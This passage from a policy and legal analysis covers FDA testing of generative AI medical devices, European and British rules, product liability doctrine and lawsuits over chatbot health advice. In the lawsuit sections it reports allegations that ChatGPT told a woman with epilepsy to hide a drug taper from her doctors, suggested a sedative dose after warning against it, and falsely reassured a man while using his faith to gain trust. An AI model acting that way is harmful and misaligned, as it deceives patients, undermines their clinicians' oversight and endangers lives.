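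| Consistency | The same quality of answer when a question is repeated, reworded or asked late in a conversation |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Acting safely | For AI agents, noticing errors in their tools and pausing for a person before irreversible steps |

Several of these elements closely match the doctor's jobs. For instance, a good test of information gathering would measure how often a chatbot asks someone in the metoprolol patient's position whether she has started any new medicines.

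The graders, including any AI graders, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the "median clinician in practice". The choice could determine the outcome in many cases, because a chatbot might do as well as the typical hurried doctor and still fall well short of what a panel would agree on with time to think.

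A good exam result does not guarantee good practice, so the next stage would be clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigor:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on what real patients entered or said in the past.
2. Shadow deployment, where the device runs in a working clinic but its output does not affect anyone's care.
3. Standardized patient interactions, with trained actors, as in Google's study of g-AMIE.
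4. Clinician adjudication, where clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which follows patients who use the device and may randomly assign them to use it or not.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That makes sense for a tool that summarizes records for a specialist, but it is riskier for direct-to-consumer AI. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment can show that a device gives the right answer to the facts it receives, but not whether a frightened person at home will supply those facts or follow the advice. Tests with actors can reveal some misunderstandings, but actors follow a script and have nothing at stake. These cheaper methods therefore leave out the behavior of real users, which is the least predictable part of a system with no professional involved.

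Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. According to Lenz, the more basic gap is that the FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for a device whose answers vary. Makers normally derive the pass mark for a test from such requirements.

### Less proof before release, more monitoring after it

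A developer may update its model several times a year, so a study of the model can be out of date before the product goes on sale. Partly for this reason, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. A maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance as the users or the model change.

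Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get products through FDA review, considers this the most important idea in the paper and has promoted it since 2024. Innolitics argues that a premarket study examines one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has not yet earned anything. It says monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

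Innolitics' clients would obviously gain from the change, but the argument for it is good when software changes this fast. However, customers would then discover some of the faults. Nobody gets hurt when a device fails a benchmark, but a fault found by monitoring may already have reached thousands of people. The change is therefore easier to defend for advice on poison ivy than for advice on chest pain. Direct-to-consumer AI is also harder to monitor than a hospital tool, because the company sees the conversation but rarely learns what happened to the person afterward.

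Lenz doubts that the FDA will let post-market data fill gaps in the evidence for new devices. The agency has suggested this before, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, whereas the proposals for testing before release seem to fit existing procedures.

Political pressure, however, favors speed. In its announcement, the FDA tied the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting innovative medical products to market faster. A pilot called TEMPO already goes further than the trade described in the paper by letting companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. If TEMPO's results are published in enough detail, they should show whether monitoring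 catches problems early enough to make up for the lack of premarket review.

Makers would also have to watch for changes that other companies make to the underlying model. A health app built on another firm's model may behave differently after an update the app's maker did not ask for. The FDA suggests that model developers could give the agency confidential information about a model's architecture, training data and known failures, which app makers could then cite in their own applications. Sharing this information would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Makers can already get certain modifications approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are often hard to specify beforehand.

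### UpDoc and the number of authorized devices

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI device. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics reports that UpDoc, whose AI follows up with patients between visits, received 510(k) clearance on December 23, 2025, for a narrow function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision.

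The disagreement may be about definitions. Innolitics describes the cleared product as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that the language model talks to the patient but fixed rules determine what happens next. The count is at least one if using a language model for the conversation makes a device generative, but the department's figure of zero could be right if the model must also make the clinical judgment. Under either definition, the FDA had not by then authorized a chatbot that reasons freely about a person's symptoms and gives advice with no clinician involved.

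UpDoc's design makes it easier to test before release. Testers can check a fixed protocol almost exhaustively. They then only need to test whether the language model collects the right facts and conveys the result accurately. But UpDoc can only help with problems that someone has written a protocol for, and the woman on metoprolol may not have one of them.

### The mental health committee

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, met to consider AI devices for mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts called for distinguishing devices sold directly to consumers from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees. They also wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

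The FDA had little relevant experience. It had authorized a handful of digital treatments for psychiatric conditions, but none used AI and most were additions to a clinician's care, according to Mondaq. Meanwhile, people were turning to products the FDA does not regulate. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health. The FDA has since said it is working on guidance about clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. That guidance would help a company like Limbic, but it would not apply to a companion chatbot whose maker never mentions depression.

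### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Many came from groups representing doctors and hospitals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want developers held responsible for safety and performance. They say developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Doctors have an interest in shifting responsibility away from themselves, but no doctor is involved to share it when AI is sold directly to consumers.

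The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the idea of a grid but wants objective criteria for placing a product on it. Without them, two companies might classify similar products differently. The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries. If a small difference in a product's position brings a much heavier burden, companies will design products to avoid crossing the boundary, and patients may be no safer.

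More importantly for direct-to-consumer AI, the Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier just because a patient uses it. It compares a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The first is clearly safer, and the grid should reflect that. But the Chamber proposes judging risk by whether adequate safeguards, including any qualified human reviewer, come between the output and the clinical decision. There is no such reviewer when a chatbot advises somebody directly about a medicine, so the Chamber's test would often put patient-facing advice in the riskier group.

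Patient groups have tended to want more oversight than the paper offers. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. MedTech Dive also described an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, in which patients asked for stronger post-market reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules.

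Regulation must also respect the constitutional division of labor in which states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. A device that has passed something like a medical exam, and then practices something like medicine, does not clearly belong under either state licensing or FDA regulation.

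None of this will produce binding rules soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. At that pace, guidance on generative AI might describe models that are no longer in use.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for professionals' decision support. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in at least Class IIa, whoever uses it. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organization called a notified body must assess products in all three classes before sale. A symptom checker that escapes enforcement in the United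 States may therefore need outside assessment in Europe.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems, which include most AI devices that need a notified body, so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. This works well in a hospital, where the Act also places duties on the organization using the system. But the Act does not place those duties on someone who uses an app privately. The developer would have to provide overseers itself or rely on the patient, who may be the person least able to oversee the system.

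These obligations were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed loosening the device rules and moving medical devices out of the group of products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

Britain still uses rules derived from older EU law, which put much medical software in the lowest class and let makers certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The agency's position on language models, set out in a 2023 blog post, is that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be a device, but a general-purpose model is unlikely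 to be one if its developer makes no medical claims. Similarly, under EU law, general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because people use it for health.

### The problem with relying on intended use

Under all three systems, therefore, a company can mostly avoid regulation by saying its product is not for medicine, even if the product answers the same question as a regulated one. UpDoc had to go through FDA review for a narrow function with a clinician in charge, but a person can ask a general chatbot about insulin without FDA review of the chatbot or a clinician overseeing the answer. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that many companies are waiting for clearer rules because nobody wants to go first.

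Supporters of device regulation can reply that the problem is where the line is drawn, and that regulators could move it. They could infer a product's intended use from what it does. Hall Render already advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as official claims when deciding whether a function is a device. A chatbot that asks about symptoms, reads connected medical records and recommends a specific action does much of what a device does, regardless of its terms of use. If the FDA cannot go that far under current law, Congress could amend the definition of a device.

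Moving the line to include general chatbots would create another problem, because they have no separate medical function to submit for review. The same model writes poems and discusses chest pain, and a developer could hardly seek clearance for every update. A workable rule would probably have to cover health conversations as a category, requiring developers to rerun benchmarks whenever the model changes and independent clinicians to review samples of the conversations. The FDA's paper already contains most of what such a rule would need, but the agency has proposed using it only when a product's maker has accepted that the product is a device.

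## The case for holding developers liable

The FDA's device rules mostly apply only when a company presents its product as medical. Supporters of liability point out that courts can act even when it doesn't. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice and gets hurt can sue under existing state law, and the company's description of its product is only one piece of evidence. Her lawyers can demand internal test results and emails. If she wins, the developer pays for her injury, whereas FDA review would not compensate her.

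A drug maker can rely on doctors to warn patients, but a developer that offers advice directly to the public has chosen to have no such intermediary, so on this view it owes its duty directly to the user. The developer also knows far more than the user does about how its model fails, and it can spread the cost of injuries over hundreds of millions of users.

Liability directly replaces only the last of the doctor's seven jobs, answering for mistakes. Supporters expect developers to take on some of the others as a result, since a developer that pays for injuries has a reason to make its chatbot ask about other medicines and refer people to medical care.

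### When drug makers must warn patients

Courts have refused even drug makers the protection of the learned intermediary doctrine when no doctor was involved, which weakens a developer's case for claiming it. In 1963 a Montana man, Glynn Davis, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic and developed paralytic polio. The risk to an adult was around one in a million. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer still had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor at the clinic had weighed the risks for each person. The judges also noted that Davis's chance of catching polio without the vaccine was about as small as his chance of catching it from the vaccine. A sensible person might therefore have declined it, so Davis needed to know the risks to decide for himself.

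The manufacturer also lost in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the decision that supplied the doctrine's three premises. A nurse at a Texas public health clinic had given the vaccine to a baby, who then developed polio. The court held that Wyeth should have warned the parents because it had reason to know that clinics like this one gave the vaccine without a doctor's judgment about each patient. OpenAI is in a similar position. It publishes a weekly count of the people who ask ChatGPT about health, so it could hardly argue that it expected a doctor to read the answers first.

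Later courts kept the vaccine exception narrow and often refused to apply it when a doctor or nurse had dealt with the patient individually. In 1986 Congress set up a no-fault compensation program and, in the same law, barred most claims that a vaccine maker should have warned recipients directly.

A second exception covers prescription drugs advertised to patients. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, directly to women on television and in magazines. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a company that advertises a drug this way can't rely on the doctrine to avoid warning patients. The court said such advertising "belies each of the premises on which the learned intermediary doctrine rests".

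Most courts that have considered *Perez* have not followed it. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt an advertising exception in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), and Arizona's did the same in *Watts v. Medicis* (2016). The main objection is that a patient who has seen an advertisement still needs a prescription, so a doctor still weighs the risks. This is a good argument for drugs, but a chatbot's developer can't rely on it, because the user can act on the answer without anyone's permission.

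These cases are analogies, since a chatbot is not a prescription product and the doctrine may never have covered it. They also remove only one of the developer's defenses, and an injured user still has to prove a claim.

### AI behind the clinician, and AI without one

In a 2026 article, Etkin and Joralemon apply the same reasoning to AI by separating two pathways. In the first, the AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records system. The doctor decides what reaches the patient, so the doctrine may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. They note that some scholars doubt whether a doctor can act as an intermediary when she cannot see how the system reached its recommendation.

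In the second pathway, the AI advises the patient directly. Etkin and Joralemon write that courts have "consistently held" that the duty is then owed to the patient. *Davis* and *Reyes* support this claim, although "consistently" is a little strong because later courts have read those decisions narrowly.

Etkin and Joralemon's more unusual argument is that doctors who never ask about AI advice may fall below the standard of care if courts come to see it as foreseeable that patients receive such advice. The existing duty to ask what a patient takes would cover a supplement she started on a chatbot's suggestion. It would not fully cover a drug she is considering, a prescription she has stopped on the chatbot's advice, or a diagnosis she has reached with its help. They want doctors to ask about chatbot use at intake and to record why they accepted or rejected any advice the patient mentions.

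For the woman on metoprolol, that question could reveal that she has been taking half a tablet. Asking takes a few seconds, so leaving it out is hard to defend, but Etkin and Joralemon cite no case in which a court has found a doctor negligent for failing to ask. A duty to ask would also make doctors partly responsible for a product they did not choose and may never have seen. Etkin and Joralemon also expect doctors to face pressure to use AI themselves, because a doctor who fails to consult a good AI tool might eventually face a malpractice claim.

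### What an injured user must prove

If the woman follows a chatbot's advice, stops her tablets and has a heart attack, she could bring several claims against the developer. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, sets out the main ones and the likely defenses in a guest post on the firm's blog. Lanphear writes for lawyers who defend companies, so her doubts about some of the defenses deserve attention.

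A **design defect** is a fault in how a product was designed rather than in how one unit was made. Courts use two tests, and some states allow both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The woman could argue that a service that discusses heart medicines so fluently ought to mention the danger of stopping one. The developer could reply that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. Etkin and Joralemon cite an experiment that helps her case, in which lay participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and found both about equally trustworthy.

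Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff usually has to identify a feasible, safer design, such as a chatbot that always asks about heart disease and other medicines before it discusses stopping a tablet. The developer might answer that more questions would make people give up, or that refusing to discuss the subject would harm people who have no doctor. The test is easier for plaintiffs in California, where they have filed most of the private suits against OpenAI. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Putting this burden on the maker matters a great deal when the maker holds nearly all the data.

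Both tests are easier to apply to some failures than to others. No engineer decided what the chatbot would say about metoprolol, so plaintiffs challenge broader choices, such as training that makes a model too agreeable or the lack of any mechanism to end a dangerous conversation. A single wrong statement about a drug interaction would be harder to connect to a particular design decision.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the danger that a developer must warn about is the chatbot's tendency to give bad advice. The danger of stopping metoprolol comes from the drug, so a chatbot's failure to mention it is better described as a flaw in how the chatbot works. Developers do give users warnings, such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Lanphear expects plaintiffs to call this warning inadequate because the product encourages the use it warns against. A tool that reads medical records and suggests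 whether to seek care is very likely to attract people who want a diagnosis.

To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Negligence does not depend on the chatbot being a product, which makes it a useful second claim. In the existing suits, plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could detect and stop harmful conversations because it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. Some also argue that a company is automatically negligent if it broke a safety statute or a licensing law, a doctrine called negligence per se.

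Every claim requires proof that the product caused the harm, and Lanphear thinks causation may be the developer's strongest defense. The woman already had heart disease. She may have read the same advice elsewhere, and she could have phoned her doctor. The developer can also say that its chatbot's answer depended on what she typed, and that she never mentioned her angina.

The plaintiff may be able to use a presumption established in *Reyes*, the Texas case. The court presumed that the parents would have heeded a proper warning, and left the manufacturer to prove otherwise. Courts in some other states, though far from all, have adopted the same presumption.

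DeVerna and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to attribute a health outcome to a particular AI output, partly because a person who receives false reassurance may never connect it with a late diagnosis. Their argument is convincing for the public as a whole, and it means lawsuits will miss many injuries. But a person who does sue often has an unusually good record of the advice. A saved chat contains every word, whereas a patient and a doctor may disagree about what the doctor said on the phone. The mother of Sam Nelson, a student whose death led to one of the suits against OpenAI, reviewed 40 hours of his logs.

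### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products and does not require a plaintiff to prove carelessness. Courts traditionally doubted that software was a product, because it is intangible and because companies license it or give it away. According to Lanphear, AI companies have argued in pending lawsuits that generative AI is a service or otherwise not a product. If judges agree, plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on negligence.

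Lanphear finds three approaches in recent decisions. Some judges examine each feature and ask whether it resembles something tangible. A federal court in California did this with parental controls and other features of social media apps. Others consider the whole app, as a Florida court did when it held that the dating app Grindr was a product because the company had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it. A third group allows claims about how software works but dismisses claims about the ideas it expresses.

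The third approach is the most difficult for people who received bad medical advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Other judges had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court considered those different because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass.

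A chatbot's answer about metoprolol resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. It consists of words about the world, as the encyclopedia does, but like a chart it comes from a technical system, and users often act on it directly. It seems closer to a chart when the chatbot uses a person's age, illnesses and medicines to produce a plan for that person, because no author wrote that plan for general readers. A bare statement that metoprolol can cause dizziness is closer to the encyclopedia.

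Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would define them as products, but Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

### Section 230, FDA approval and terms of use

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as publishers of information that others provide, so people generally cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because the company's own model writes the answer. The developer might still invoke it when a chatbot merely quotes a website, but Lanphear expects the defense to be of limited use for AI health advice.

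Section 230 has not shielded social media companies from all claims, even though they host other people's posts. DLA Piper (2024) describes a federal ruling that dismissed some claims against them under Section 230 and the First Amendment but let others about defective design and missing warnings proceed. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California state judge again rejected the Section 230 defense in November 2025 and sent three cases toward trial.

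Device regulation could give developers a better defense against lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a Class III device blocks most state claims about its design and warnings. A 510(k) clearance usually doesn't block these claims. Strict federal approval of health chatbots might therefore block the lawsuits that supporters of liability rely on. Patients also can't sue merely because a company failed to submit its product to the FDA, since only the government can enforce that requirement.

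In their terms of use, companies typically tell people not to rely on a chatbot in place of a professional, and limit the damages they will pay. In American law, a standard contract generally cannot excuse a product's maker from liability for physical injury, so these terms matter more as evidence that the company warned the user. Lanphear points out that a chatbot can undermine its own terms. If a user asks whether she is getting medical advice and the chatbot's answer contradicts the disclaimer, a jury may give the disclaimer little weight. Arbitration clauses may protect companies better, because they can move a dispute out of court.

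Developers will also say that users made their own choices. An adult who stops a prescribed drug against advice has contributed to any harm that results. In most states this reduces the damages but doesn't end the case, and courts have been skeptical of misuse arguments when a product's design invites the behavior. The defense is stronger if the chatbot told the woman to phone her doctor and she didn't than if it told her there was no need.

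### Garcia and the question it left open

The first major ruling came in a case about a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the app had made him emotionally dependent on its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

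On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) emphasizes this limit. Conway also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally caused emotional distress.

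Conway decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. She did not find that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. Character Technologies settled in January 2026, before any appeal, and ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the company and Google settled with five families in all. ArentFox Schiff also describes the ruling as a rejection of Section 230, but Character Technologies had not relied on that statute in its motion, so the order is weak evidence that Section 230 does not bar such claims.

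*Garcia* therefore helps plaintiffs less than its fame suggests. A single trial judge's order does not bind other courts, and Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas leaves it unclear how the ruling applies to medical advice. A claim that an app misdescribed a drug is at least partly about the ideas it expressed, unlike a claim that it should have ended a dangerous conversation.

### The cases against OpenAI

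OpenAI faces the largest group of suits. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it and that its safeguards did not respond adequately to his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its formal answer that November, it said he had misused the service in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

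In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate *Raine* and 11 other cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order did not decide whether the plaintiffs were right. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who still don't know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

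A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, and ChatGPT's alleged role in the deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the case while the state cases continue. That ruling was also procedural.

Most of the early suits involve suicide or delusions. Four newer ones come closer to the advice a doctor or pharmacist would give.

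*Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, filed in May 2026, concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. He had asked ChatGPT about adding a sedative to kratom, a herbal drug. According to the logs, ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, then suggested an amount anyway. He died hours later from the combined effects of depressants. He had also been drinking. His parents want the court to hold OpenAI responsible for his death and to pause ChatGPT Health. OpenAI can point to the alcohol, but the warning may not help it much, since a user could reasonably take the suggested amount to be safe.

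In *Winters v. OpenAI* (July 2026), Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a disorder of the autonomic nervous system and drew up a recovery plan. He says it repeatedly told him that symptoms including dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious, and used his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust. In July 2025 a massive blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. He says his doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT's disclaimers became less frequent over time, and that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of emotional overreliance before his injury.

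OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Winters, who is suing the company, wants more than money. According to ArentFox Schiff, he is asking that ChatGPT automatically end conversations in health emergencies and refuse to diagnose or treat, and that GPT-4o, the model he used, be destroyed. A court that ordered those refusals would set policy for every ChatGPT user, including those with no doctor, based on one man's case.

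In October 2026 David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, sued over mental health advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his allegations that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. The timing alone does not show that ChatGPT caused them, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are already getting worse.

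The parents of Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle software engineer with epilepsy, sued the same month in a case much like the metoprolol example. Wan feared that her epilepsy medicine was making it hard to find words in English before job interviews. According to *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), a report on the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה, 2026), her parents say that GPT-4o gave her a plan for coming off the drug within weeks, told her to hide it from her doctors, and encouraged her to continue after she began having seizures. She died in February 2026. Her parents also accuse ChatGPT of effectively practicing medicine without a license (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI replied that the version she used is no longer available and that the company has since improved responses in sensitive and urgent situations.

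If the logs support her parents, this may be the strongest of the four cases on causation. Stopping an epilepsy drug quickly is a known cause of dangerous seizures, and a chatbot that told a patient to conceal her plan would have kept it from the person most likely to prevent them. The case also shows how slowly lawsuits work as oversight. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and most people will have been using its successors for years by the time a jury considers what it told her.

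State governments are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A claim about misleading marketing can avoid some of the difficulty of proving that a particular answer caused an injury, so it may suit the many harms that are too small to hire a lawyer over. Because the suits are separate, courts in nine states could reach different conclusions about the same product.

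### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian case shows how simple liability can be when a company's chatbot gives wrong information about the company's own services. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterward. The airline did not allow claims after purchase, as another page on its site explained, and it refused his.

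In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

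The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But the legal theory, negligent misrepresentation, did not require it to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The theory would be harder to use against the developer of a general chatbot. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer and could easily have got them right, whereas OpenAI's chatbot answers questions about other companies' drugs.

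### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles by statute part of what American courts are still debating. It covers software, including AI, whether the software runs on the user's device or the company provides it as an online service. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm, and a company cannot exclude its liability by contract.

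Two sets of rules address the problem that the developer has most of the evidence:

1. **Disclosure.** If the injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. **Presumptions.** The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must also presume that the defect was the cause.

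Another presumption, which may matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its cause, even after disclosure. The injured person then need only show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Someone in Wan's position could ask for the developer's tests of how the model handles epilepsy medicines, and would not have to explain how its training produced the advice. American plaintiffs can already obtain internal documents through discovery, so the disclosure rule will make more difference in European countries where courts rarely order disclosure.

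The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so residents of a country that misses the deadline may have to rely for a while on the older rules, which date from 1985 and do not mention software.

The directive does not fully settle whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books or media files, is not a product. The EU's highest court took a similar position under the old rules in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for pain but told readers to leave it on for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

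A chatbot's developer will argue that wrong advice about a heart medicine is also just information. A user can reply that the newspaper only printed the columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot's software produced the advice. The reply seems right when software bases its answer on one person's symptoms and medicines, but European courts will have to decide whether the directive supports it.

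## The case for giving AI services a professional's duties

Lawsuits over chatbot advice often stall over disputes about whether a chatbot is a product and whether its answers are part of it. Supporters of professional duties would rather ask what work the service does. They argue that a service doing a doctor's or pharmacist's work should pass a comparable entry test, owe comparable duties to the person it advises, and face comparable discipline when it fails. The patient relies on the advice in the same way whether a person or a model gives it.

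The reasons for licensing doctors apply quite well to chatbots. Patients can't easily judge medical skill, and bad advice may do them permanent harm. AI in a hospital is used within a system of licensing, malpractice law and institutional review, as DeVerna and colleagues point out, but consumer chatbots operate outside all three. Etkin and Joralemon write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* that malpractice standards do not cover an unlicensed algorithm, and that no court has yet said what a reasonable AI system would do. Licensing could set that standard before anyone is hurt.

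A professional's duties can also require AI services to give more help. Doctors may not prescribe illegal drugs, but they may counsel people who use them, and Etkin and Joralemon note that professional guidelines encourage this. Etkin and Joralemon would hold chatbots to a similar principle, so that refusing to discuss a dangerous combination of drugs would count as a failure.

### Exams, residency and renewal

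Three proposals show what licensing might involve. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) bases its approach on the stages of a clinician's career. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) focuses on systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

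| Proposal | Entry test | Supervision | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | National board exams for AI, then a "residency" in accredited health systems | Each hospital's AI committee, plus updated exams every year | A licensing board could order fixes, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the license |
| Bergman and colleagues | At least the human median on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, then supervised work in a clinic | Clinicians review cases at first; monitoring continues, with renewal every year or two | A federal office could refuse renewal; the institution using the AI also carries responsibility |
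| Cicero Institute | A state decision within 90 days, then two years on a provisional license | The state may cap patient numbers or require physician review during those two years | The state could fine the company, or suspend or revoke its license |

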